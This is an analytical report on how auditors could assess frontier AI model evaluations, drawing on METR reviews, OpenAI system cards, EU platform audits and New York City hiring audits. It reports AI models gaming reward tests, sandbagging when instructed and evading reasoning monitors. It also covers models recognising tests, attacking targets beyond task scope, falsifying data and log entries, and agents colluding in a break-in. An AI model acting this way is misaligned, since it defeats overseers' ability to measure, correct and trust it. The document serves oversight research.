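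Financial auditors face a similar difficulty with debts. To confirm that a company owns a van, an auditor can inspect it. To confirm that the company has no unrecorded debts, she has to search the places where a debt would probably show up, such as bills paid after the end of the year, and she can't search everywhere. Similarly, one verified success shows that a model has a dangerous ability, but a failed attempt to elicit that ability, as in red-teaming, doesn't show that the model lacks it.

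### Three estimates for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR counted it as cheating when a model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task forbade. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon estimate changed enormously depending on how METR scored these attempts.

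| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. Each way of treating the cheating attempts is defensible, because a model that cheats may be unable to do the task without cheating or may have found a quicker way. Leaving the attempts out also removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Even the full set has few long tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more.

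METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable expert judgement, but an auditor would be uneasy about both kinds of evidence. The scores came from the company under review, and the trend would miss a sudden jump, which a threshold test should catch. OpenAI also had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on its non-public information. METR wrote that it had not changed any conclusions after OpenAI's review, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

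### Faulty tests

Sometimes the test itself is flawed. In February 2026, OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, because of contamination, meaning that models may have seen the tasks during training (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). It recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but had withdrawn that recommendation by July.

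OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision on each, judging 200 to be broken. Five experienced engineers separately reviewed all 286 and judged 249 to be broken. Some tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions because they checked for details the instructions never mentioned, while others had tests that accepted incomplete solutions.

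These faults can raise or lower a score, so an auditor can't simply add a safety margin. The best models had passed 80.3 percent of the tasks. If 30 percent of the tasks were broken, at most 70 points of that score could have come from sound tasks, and at least 10 must have come from broken ones. Some of those passes may be genuine, but others may reflect incomplete work that the test failed to catch.

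OpenAI's review is a good model for an auditor, because checking a test's questions is slow but straightforward. Reviewing each of 286 tasks five times takes 1,430 reviews, which would occupy one engineer for about nine months if each took an hour. Even then, the two groups differed by 49 tasks, and the engineers didn't check the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

Biology tests can be faulty in less obvious ways. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document it published with that model in September, describes a test in which models had to pick out proteins that would bind to a target. The test was meant to hide the fact that each set of five proteins contained exactly one that would bind, but some interim versions of Astra inferred this from a setting in the test environment that had "single_true" in its name. OpenAI has since retired the test.

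### A failed attempt doesn't show inability

Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the effort to get a model's best performance. If they don't try hard enough, a capable model will look harmless. OpenAI calls its test results a lower bound on what its models can do, since better prompts, longer runs or further training could bring out more ability than its testers saw.

In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra had to find and exploit unknown flaws in a web browser without expert help. It took 29 hours to succeed against a version that lacked some of the usual protections, so an evaluator who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. Astra needed another 12 hours to break the official release.

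Refusals cause a similar problem. A model trained to refuse dangerous biology questions will score poorly on a biology test, whatever it knows. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33 percent, or 38 correct answers, below OpenAI's threshold of 80 percent, or 48 answers. When OpenAI counted every refusal or incomplete safe answer as correct, the score rose to 90 percent, or 54 answers. Astra would therefore have reached the threshold if it knew the answers to 10 of the 16 questions it had declined to answer fully. An auditor who saw only the first score would have misjudged how much it showed about Astra's knowledge.

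Evaluators can reduce this problem by testing a version of the model without refusal training. They have no equally good remedy for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning and looked specifically for sandbagging caught fewer than 11 percent of the cases. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert sandbagging by Astra. These results aren't evidence that Astra sandbags without instructions. But an auditor relying on a low score would need some reason beyond OpenAI's monitor to rule sandbagging out.

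### Models that recognise tests

A model that detects a test may behave differently in real use, just as a restaurant may be cleaner than usual when its staff recognise the health inspector.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can spot tests. It had 12 models classify 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. A score of 0.89 means that, given one record of each kind, the model would rate the one from a test as more test-like about 89 percent of the time. Within each company's family of closed models, the newest did best.

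The study measured whether models can recognise tests when asked, not whether they do so unprompted or change their behaviour. Its results also depended on the wording of the question and on which model had produced the records from real use. Even so, a developer can't assume that models will mistake its tests for real work.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that they had trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from its users. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. But they also found evidence that awareness of being tested reduced covert behaviour, so they couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language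 Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

Models can also recognise a test without saying so. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 could often do this. Counting how often a model mentions being tested therefore gives only a minimum for how often it recognises a test. Even this minimum was high for Astra, which Apollo Research found mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 percent of samples at one setting and 50.6 percent at the highest. Apollo told OpenAI that, given this awareness and only three days of testing, Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intend.

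Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the scope of its task in simulated cybersecurity exercises. Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the setting might be fake. If it attacked only when it correctly recognised the setting as fake, the result is weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. The institute couldn't yet tell whether this was the case, and was running more experiments.

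At least one evaluator has already responded as an auditor would. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model too often mentioned being tested. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique on LessWrong, identifies the evaluator as Apollo Research and the developer as Anthropic. The refusal was close to what auditors call a disclaimer of opinion, and a developer shouldn't present it as a favourable result.

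Comparisons between models may be more reliable than absolute claims. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its monitor flagged 53 percent fewer serious problems with Astra. Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6 percent of tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model mentioned being tested, the reduction was about 57 percent. This is decent evidence that Astra behaved better than Sol on these tasks, though OpenAI could not exclude tasks in which a model recognized a test without saying so.

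### Less readable reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Auditors could use it much as they use a company's working papers. An expert said in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could reconstruct the Hugging Face break-in.

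OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra acknowledges that this record has become less useful. Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and better at controlling what it wrote there. In one set of tests, OpenAI gave models instructions about the form or content of their reasoning. For reasoning of similar length, Astra followed them 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for the earlier GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute found that, without writing anything down, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol could only solve problems that take under 4 minutes.

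Most of the worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. Monitors that could also see the model's actions did much better, and in several of the tests they caught every case. An auditor should therefore ask for records of actions as well as reasoning, and give the reasoning less weight when nothing else supports it. A reasoning record that the model can control has the same weakness as a server log that any engineer can edit. OpenAI also sees a need for audit techniques that go beyond reading a model's reasoning.

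A clean record can therefore be hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehavior. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection.

In an earlier review, METR (2026) dealt with this difficulty by examining Anthropic's claims about Claude Opus 4.6 one at a time. Anthropic claimed that its assessment had found no evidence of dangerous goals, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. The first claim is reassuring only if the second is true, so an auditor would need separate evidence for each.

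### One failure in a million

Some failures would matter even if they were extremely rare. Suppose a developer claims that its model takes a seriously harmful action in fewer than one in a million tasks. The formula that Larkfield's auditor used for daily reviews gives the number of failure-free trials she would need to be 95 percent confident:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.000001) ≈ 3 million

At $1 a trial, that would cost $3 million, which a large developer could afford. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million trials. If customers gave the model 100 million tasks a day, a rate of one in a million would still mean 100 harmful actions a day.

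The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. A developer could run 300 test scenarios 10,000 times each and report 3 million clean trials. But if the harmful action depends mainly on the scenario, the developer has in effect tested only 300 cases, and can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 1 percent of scenarios would cause a failure.

The trials must also represent real use. In a simulated research task, Apollo Research explained to Astra how inaccurate data would cause harm, and Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. Applied to those runs alone, the formula gives a failure rate below about 1 in 6,700. But without the explanation, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or about 1 in 590. In the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when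 the institute ruled out internet access more explicitly. Real users will write instructions that no tester thought of, and some will look for wording that causes a failure.

Finally, a trial is clean only if nothing went wrong, and a monitor can miss failures. If it catches only one failure in ten, she needs 30 million trials instead of 3 million, and if it catches none, no number of trials is enough. In its simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI found no case at its highest level of severity, where a harmful action is part of a broader plan. If the monitor missed nothing, the formula limits the rate of such cases to about 1 in 18,000. But a model with a broader plan would have the most reason to avoid the monitor.

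Testing the most dangerous situations an auditor can think of is still a good way to find failures. But as with the public holidays she added to her sample of daily reviews, she can't use the results to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use.

### How large an error is material?

In a financial audit, materiality starts with a sum of money, often about 5 percent of profit before tax, which auditors then adjust. If the bakery company earned $4 million before tax, the threshold would be about $200,000, and $300,000 of mouldy flour would exceed it.

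Expected harm is an obvious replacement for a sum of money, but in practice an auditor couldn't use it to calculate the threshold. Suppose an engineered epidemic would kill a million people, and a mistake in a biology test hid an increase in its yearly probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. Expected deaths would rise from 10 to 100 a year, which most readers would surely want to know, but the auditor has no way to get those probabilities from a test score.

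It would be more practical to ask whether the error could change a decision. A safety framework usually attaches consequences to a result, such as stronger safeguards or a delay. An error is then material if correcting it could move the model across the threshold for those consequences. On Astra's test of practical laboratory knowledge, the treatment of refusals is clearly material because it moves the score from below 80 percent to above it. On a separate virology test, the same adjustment raised the score from 55.78 to 63.11 percent, but both scores were above the threshold of about 31 percent, so the outcome was the same.

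Under this rule, a one-point error near a threshold could be material even if a twenty-point error far from it was not. The auditor would also have to treat uncertainty as material whenever the plausible scores fall on both sides of the threshold. The rule's weakness is that it takes the developer's thresholds as given. If a threshold is far too high, even a serious mistake may look immaterial, so the rule works for auditing whether a developer complied with its thresholds but not whether those thresholds are adequate.

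Some errors should count as material whatever their size. Accountants already treat a small misstatement this way if it hides a crime or turns a loss into a profit. The equivalent at an AI developer might be switching off the only effective safeguard on a model above the threshold, even for an hour. Auditors would have to decide in advance which errors qualify, preferably with outside experts, or they would be tempted to excuse any that turned out to be harmless.

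### Auditing a capability like an estimate

Auditors routinely assess figures that nobody can know for certain, which is the best argument that they could assess model capabilities. Suppose a bank has lent $500 million and expects to lose 2 percent of it, or $10 million, to borrowers who don't repay. The auditor can test the bank's method, data and assumptions, as she would with a specialist's work, and make her own estimate. If hers runs from $9 million to $13 million, the bank's figure is acceptable. If the bank had estimated $6 million, she would ask for a correction. She also checks for bias by comparing the bank's earlier estimates with what borrowers actually failed to repay. If the estimates were too low five years in a row, the bank is probably biased toward underestimating its losses.

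Now suppose that Larkfield's framework requires extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon of 100 hours or more, because such a model might automate much of AI research. The company reports a time horizon of 11 hours, and its underlying results match those METR got for GPT-5.6 Sol.

To test the method, the auditor first asks a specialist whether completing long programming tasks is a good measure of the ability to automate research, since research also involves choosing what to study. She also checks whether Larkfield decided how to score cheating before it saw the results. To test the data, her team rereads a sample of attempts to see whether the company identified cheating correctly. The team also checks a sample of tasks for faults, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Pro. She would also notice how few tasks are long enough to provide evidence about a 100-hour threshold.

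The auditor next examines the assumptions. One is that the testers got the model's best performance, which she can examine by having her own specialists spend a few weeks trying to improve on it. Another is that the threshold is in the right place. OpenAI based two of its newer biology thresholds partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and wrote that setting them was difficult. An auditor could check whom a company asked and how much they disagreed, but she would have no known correct threshold to compare with the company's.

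Then she makes her own range, which runs from 5 hours to more than 270 because she has no accepted reason to reject two of the three ways of scoring. The 100-hour threshold is well inside that range, so she can't conclude that the model is below it. The same approach could have produced a clear answer for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose time horizon METR estimated at between 75 and 350 minutes. Even the top of that range is under 6 hours, far below the 100-hour threshold. The estimate method works best when a model is far from the threshold, which is when people need the audit least.

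An auditor would probably contribute most by looking for management bias. Larkfield had three results and reported the lowest. An auditor would ask who chose that result and whether the company had scored its earlier models in the same way. Replacing a test after a bad result would be another warning sign. OpenAI retired two biology tests with the Astra release, but said it had been working on replacements before it started testing Astra. It also published Astra's scores on the old tests, and both were below the thresholds. An auditor could confirm the dates from internal records and would probably be satisfied.

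An auditor should be more sceptical when a company replaces a test with the opinions of its own staff. According to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, Anthropic's conclusion about one model's autonomy rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, after formal tests had stopped giving clear answers. The critique is a forum post, and the employees may well have been right, but an auditor would count their answers only as inquiry, meaning evidence obtained by asking people.

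### What is missing

Bank auditors have generally accepted ways to estimate losses, and a bank that departs from them has to explain why. METR's three figures show no equivalent agreement about model capabilities. A standard rule for scoring cheating would make companies' results easier to compare, even if nobody could prove it was the best one. Developers would also need common rules on refusals, how long to let a model try, and how much effort to put into improving its performance.

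A deeper problem is that auditors can't check an estimate of a model's time horizon against later outcomes. The bank's auditor learns within a few years how many borrowers failed to repay, but nobody finds out a model's true time horizon, and a year without a catastrophe is little evidence that the estimate was right.

Developers could create some partial outcomes by keeping old models and retesting them a year later with better methods. If a model first scored 11 hours and later scored 30, the auditor could measure how far the company had underestimated the model. After ten such retests, she could begin to see whether the errors tended in one direction.

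An auditor could also check a company's predictions about frequent, minor failures. OpenAI's simulation predicted about half as many serious flags for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol in internal coding work. An auditor could later compare that prediction with what OpenAI's monitoring recorded, allowing for changes in the tasks and the monitor. A good record on such predictions would make the company's methods more credible for common problems, but it would be much weaker evidence about an event that had never happened.

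### What could the auditor conclude?

With current methods, an auditor could give reasonable assurance on how a developer tested its model. She could confirm that the developer ran the promised test on the right version, used the stated scoring rule, and reported the result accurately. She could also conclude that a model has reached a threshold if her team verified a clear success and ruled out cheating and contamination.

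The claim that a model has not reached a threshold is much harder to support. When the model is far below it, several sound tests agree and specialists have tried hard to raise the score, she might defensibly report that the evidence supports the developer's conclusion, for that version and those methods. She shouldn't extend this to everything the model might do with other tools or further training. When her range includes the threshold, she should say that she can't reach a conclusion. In the Larkfield example, her report might read:

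"Larkfield ran the required test on the version it released and scored it by its stated rule, which gave a time horizon of 11 hours. Two other reasonable scoring rules gave 71 hours and more than 270 hours. We did not obtain sufficient appropriate evidence to conclude whether the model is below the company's threshold of 100 hours, and we express no opinion on that question."

Limited assurance would require her to write that nothing had come to her attention to suggest the model was above the threshold. That would be false, because under two of the three scoring rules the model might be above it. Even with one low score and no conflicting results, the statement could mislead readers if the test was unlikely to reveal the ability.

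Larkfield might still say publicly that its model was below the threshold. The auditor would then have to apply the Illinois ban on misleading statements by checking what basis the company had for the claim and whether it had disclosed the other two results. She can check both from the company's records without knowing what the model can really do.

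## What have comparable audits and reviews achieved?

Auditors in the European Union already have to judge how well large technology companies manage loosely defined risks. By the end of 2025, they had completed two rounds of reports on the biggest online platforms. New York City has required outside audits of hiring software since 2023. Neither requirement covers catastrophic risk, but an Illinois auditor can learn from the results of both. The closest work at AI developers is a series of reviews by METR, which doesn't call them audits.

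### Europe's audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires social networks, marketplaces, search engines and similar services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Zornetta notes in *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) that before these audits, the public relied mostly on the platforms' own figures, and critics often doubted that these were complete.

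The European Commission's *Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* requires reasonable assurance. According to the official summary on EUR-Lex, an auditor can conclude that a platform complied ("positive"), complied but should improve ("positive with comments"), or did not comply ("negative"). An auditor who lacks evidence can also disclaim a conclusion.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) found that 17 of the first 19 reports used ISAE 3000, the international assurance standard. KPMG couldn't tell which standard the auditors had followed in the other two, on Wikipedia and X. A year later BDO (2025), an accounting firm, audited X under ISAE 3000. Accountants can therefore apply the standard to subjects far from finance, such as content moderation.

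The results below come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). The percentages exclude duties on which the auditor couldn't reach a conclusion.

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion positive | 0 | 1 |
| Overall opinion positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
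| Single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions look much worse than the conclusions on single duties because one negative conclusion normally makes the whole opinion negative. If a platform had 60 duties and an independent 6 percent chance of failing each one, its chance of passing all 60 would be 0.94⁶⁰, or about 2 percent. Readers learn little from such an opinion, since a platform that missed one deadline gets the same result as one that failed half its duties. An Illinois auditor could avoid this by giving a qualified opinion that names the exception.

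Compliance seems to have improved between the two rounds, but the figures aren't strictly comparable because four platforms were new in 2025 and the auditors had gained a year's experience. Wikipedia went from being the only platform without a negative conclusion to having the highest share of them. Part of that change may come from how KPMG counted conclusions, because Wikipedia's second auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the law and KPMG applied that conclusion to every duty in the article. KPMG sells this kind of audit, so it has an interest in showing that audits work, though it acknowledged there was little evidence yet that platforms' fixes to their content moderation would last.

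Platforms most often failed the clearly defined duty to promptly tell people who report illegal content what they decided and how to challenge the decision. In the second round, 43 percent of conclusions on this duty were negative, up from 15 percent in the first. Negative conclusions on the rules for recommendation systems fell to zero, from between 13 and 25 percent a year earlier.

The auditors also struggled to rely on the platforms' internal controls. In the first round they examined results directly for about 80 percent of duties, sometimes alongside tests of controls. At Zalando, an online clothing shop, the second-round auditors never found the controls alone strong enough to support a conclusion. AI developers' controls will probably be just as immature in 2028, so an Illinois auditor should plan to spend more time on logs and less on procedures than she would at a bank.

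### How the auditors handled systemic risk

Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA are the nearest equivalent to an AI developer's safety framework. They require a platform to assess the "systemic risks" of its service, such as harm to children or to elections, take reasonable measures to reduce them, and keep the documents behind its assessment. In the second round of audits, 87 percent of conclusions on keeping documents were fully positive, compared with 32 percent on assessing risks and 30 percent on reducing them.

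Only 5 percent of the remaining conclusions about assessing risks were negative, and 9 percent of those about reducing them. Auditors mostly chose "positive with comments", which allowed them to express doubts without finding a breach. The platforms may have complied and needed only to improve their paperwork, but it is also hard for an auditor to fail a company without an agreed level of risk to compare it with.

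DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) favours the second explanation. In the first round, auditors checked whether platforms had a documented process, had linked each risk to a measure, and had paperwork that broadly matched the law. Only X received any negative conclusions on these two articles. Suppose the managers of a video app decide that its recommendations keep teenagers awake, and add a bedtime reminder. An auditor making these checks can confirm that the reminder exists and that the managers linked it to the risk, but won't learn whether teenagers sleep more.

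The missing benchmarks made this worse. According to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), some platforms defined their own benchmarks for compliance. KPMG found many of these ambiguous or hard to audit, and some platforms hadn't included the likelihood and impact of each risk in their assessments. A year later KPMG still attributed the large number of comments to the "broad and subjective interpretation" of the two articles and said further guidance was needed.

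In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, under which merely asking users their age is no longer enough. Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026), in *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, expect the guidelines to influence the 2025–26 audits, although they are not binding on platforms. A comparable guideline for AI developers might be that a multiple-choice quiz alone is not an adequate test for biological-weapons uplift. An auditor could apply that rule even if nobody had agreed on an acceptable level of risk.

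### Silence during investigations

Auditors withheld conclusions on some of the most important questions because the European Commission was already investigating those issues. In the first round, nine of the 19 platforms received several disclaimers. In the second, the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion because of the number of open investigations. KPMG explained that an open investigation could prevent auditors from getting all the documents and understanding they needed.

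A regulator's investigation is a legitimate reason for a disclaimer, but the public then gets the least information about the companies that worry the regulator most. The same could happen in Illinois if the Attorney General opened a case against a developer. An auditor could still report the facts she had established, such as the date of a biology test, and disclaim only the conclusion that depended on the investigation.

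X's case shows how confusing audit results can be. According to KPMG, X received no negative conclusion on any single duty in 2025, and its overall opinion was negative because of the number of investigations. Someone who only counted negative conclusions would have thought X one of the most compliant platforms in Europe. But in December the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its public archive of advertisements lacked essential data. BDO, X's auditor, may have reached no conclusion on the relevant duties, in which case the audit and the fine don't contradict each other.

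The Commission's enforcement is hard to link to the audits. By January 2026 it had sent 58 formal requests for information and opened 15 investigations. It had concluded three of these, one with a fine and two with binding promises from the company. According to Gjorgjiev and colleagues, many of the open investigations date from the first half of 2024, months before the first audit reports came out, so the audits can't have prompted those. The Commission may still use the reports as evidence.

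### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish the results and notify applicants. The main measure is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

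If a tool selects 50 percent of men and 20 percent of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.4. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.4 on time has complied with the law, although the employer may be violating other laws against discrimination.

The city left most of the method to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that auditors must decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers can leave some periods out of the historical data if they disclose this. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) also identified problems with the reliability of the data and with which demographic groups the tests include.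 Their complaint that the legal tests are too narrow is plausible, though they have a commercial interest in making it because they sell software for these audits.

For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Wright and colleagues couldn't conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their software is covered. The study uses the term "null compliance" for cases where an employer has no public report and outsiders can't tell whether it is breaking the law or doesn't use such software.

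Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results had a reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them, so the published audits are poor evidence about hiring software in general.

### An audit of the enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of how well New York City enforced Local Law 144. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the audit examined the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's office normally conducts performance audits under GAGAS, the government auditing standards, so it probably did so here.

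The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that the city had missed, according to the compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). These weren't proven breaches, and one company could account for several of them, but the difference is too large to explain by a few borderline cases. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", citing inaccurate reviews and poor handling of complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had particular trouble identifying employers that disclosed nothing.

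The comparison worked much like the back-checks in Gujarat. The auditors had definite criteria, such as whether a company had posted an audit, which let them establish that the city had missed likely breaches without having to examine any algorithms. Their audit therefore provides no evidence about whether the software discriminates.

The Comptroller made 13 recommendations and the city agreed to adopt most of them, but this came almost two and a half years after the law took effect.

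### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe through sabotage, for example by secretly weakening safety research or planting flaws in code. METR had reviewed a similar report on earlier models in 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes how it reviewed the new one.

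Anthropic gave a small METR team an unredacted draft of its report on February 11, along with a draft of its internal review. Over the next two weeks, METR asked more than two dozen questions in a shared chat channel and in comments on the document. METR accepted no fee, as is its usual policy. It didn't follow an auditing standard, but it graded each of Anthropic's claims on whether the evidence was clear, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed. It called an issue "critical" if it was severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion, which is close to the auditing concept of materiality.

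METR found no critical issues and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But it was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from its testers. It also criticised the evidence on what the model could do. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether, with better tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and had reported that none thought so. METR pointed out that five had first answered that this was likely or already possible. They changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

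An auditor would share that worry and would want to see the first answers, the follow-up messages and any similar messages to the 11 employees who had answered no. If Anthropic questioned only the answers it didn't expect, the final result would be biased even if nobody intended it.

METR also admitted that it would have been less confident in its overall conclusion if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That evidence didn't exist before the release, so the same review done then would have given weaker support for releasing the model.

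METR sent Anthropic its draft review on February 25, and by March 3 Anthropic had revised its report enough for METR to remove two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions of the report and recommended the first review to readers because it covered what Anthropic had originally written. It also published two versions in May (METR, 2026), when it reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated AI research. Illinois auditors could do the same, because a reader who sees only the final report can't tell which problems the auditor had to point out.

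Most of the changes improved Anthropic's argument without changing the model. One of METR's recommendations would have affected the risk more directly. Anthropic was monitoring about 10 percent of the use of Claude Code, its programming tool, and METR recommended monitoring nearly all of it.

The terms of METR's review were weaker than an audit would require. Anthropic could redact sensitive information and veto publication. It didn't use the veto, and METR rephrased only one minor point to protect confidential details. METR wants to remove the general veto from future agreements. Until then, readers can't know whether a developer has suppressed an unfavourable review.

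### METR's investigation at OpenAI

METR got much closer to the raw evidence when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the AI agents that OpenAI had been running in a hacking test and had meant to keep isolated from each other. METR found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through a shared message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve properly, and METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored.

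Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI for their analysis. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers, and read the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of what each agent did and how it reasoned.

OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted in its draft that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and gave it a much larger one. To check that set, METR drew a random sample of 100 messages and looked for the transcript behind each. It estimated that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95 percent of the activity on the message board. Auditors use this kind of completeness test, and METR could do it only because it had obtained the messages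 separately from the transcripts.

About 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that the agents themselves had falsified, all of them small experiments as far as METR could see. Auditors are used to the possibility that managers have altered a record, but falsification by the AI agents under investigation would be new to most of them. A developer should therefore keep a copy of its logs where its models can't reach it, and an auditor should check that the models can't.

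The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read in six days, so METR relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. The same model accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. METR found errors in the analysis, including a large amount of missing data in one early chart, and couldn't rule out that the model had misled it. In its review of Anthropic's report, METR had recommended using several different models for important checks. OpenAI's transcripts were probably too sensitive to send to a competitor's model, but an auditor in that position should at least have people reread a random sample.

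OpenAI controlled much of the scope. It set the dates, which left out earlier incidents in training and a later compromise of its own systems. It agreed to seven questions about what the agents did and why. The agreement excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how much damage the attack did, and whether the company's investigation and planned fixes were adequate. METR therefore could not judge whether OpenAI had followed its safety framework. The Decoder reports that METR has acknowledged that a full investigation of an incident's causes could take weeks or months.

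OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, and it limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR could indicate where it disagreed with an important redaction. METR also disclosed that, while drafting, its team was aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. This affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions, though METR stood by its conclusions. GAO would probably class this as undue influence, even if OpenAI never made a threat.

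| Audit requirement | Review of Anthropic's report | Investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable criteria | Partly met: METR published its own grading scale, but used no outside standard | Not met: METR answered factual questions and didn't measure OpenAI against any rule |
| No fee from the company | Met | Met, apart from the computing credits |
| Control over scope | Partly met: METR chose which claims to question | Not met: OpenAI set the dates and had to agree to the questions |
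| Direct evidence | Mostly not met: METR relied on documents and staff answers | Partly met: METR read original records, but OpenAI extracted them |
| Disclosure of limits | Met | Met |
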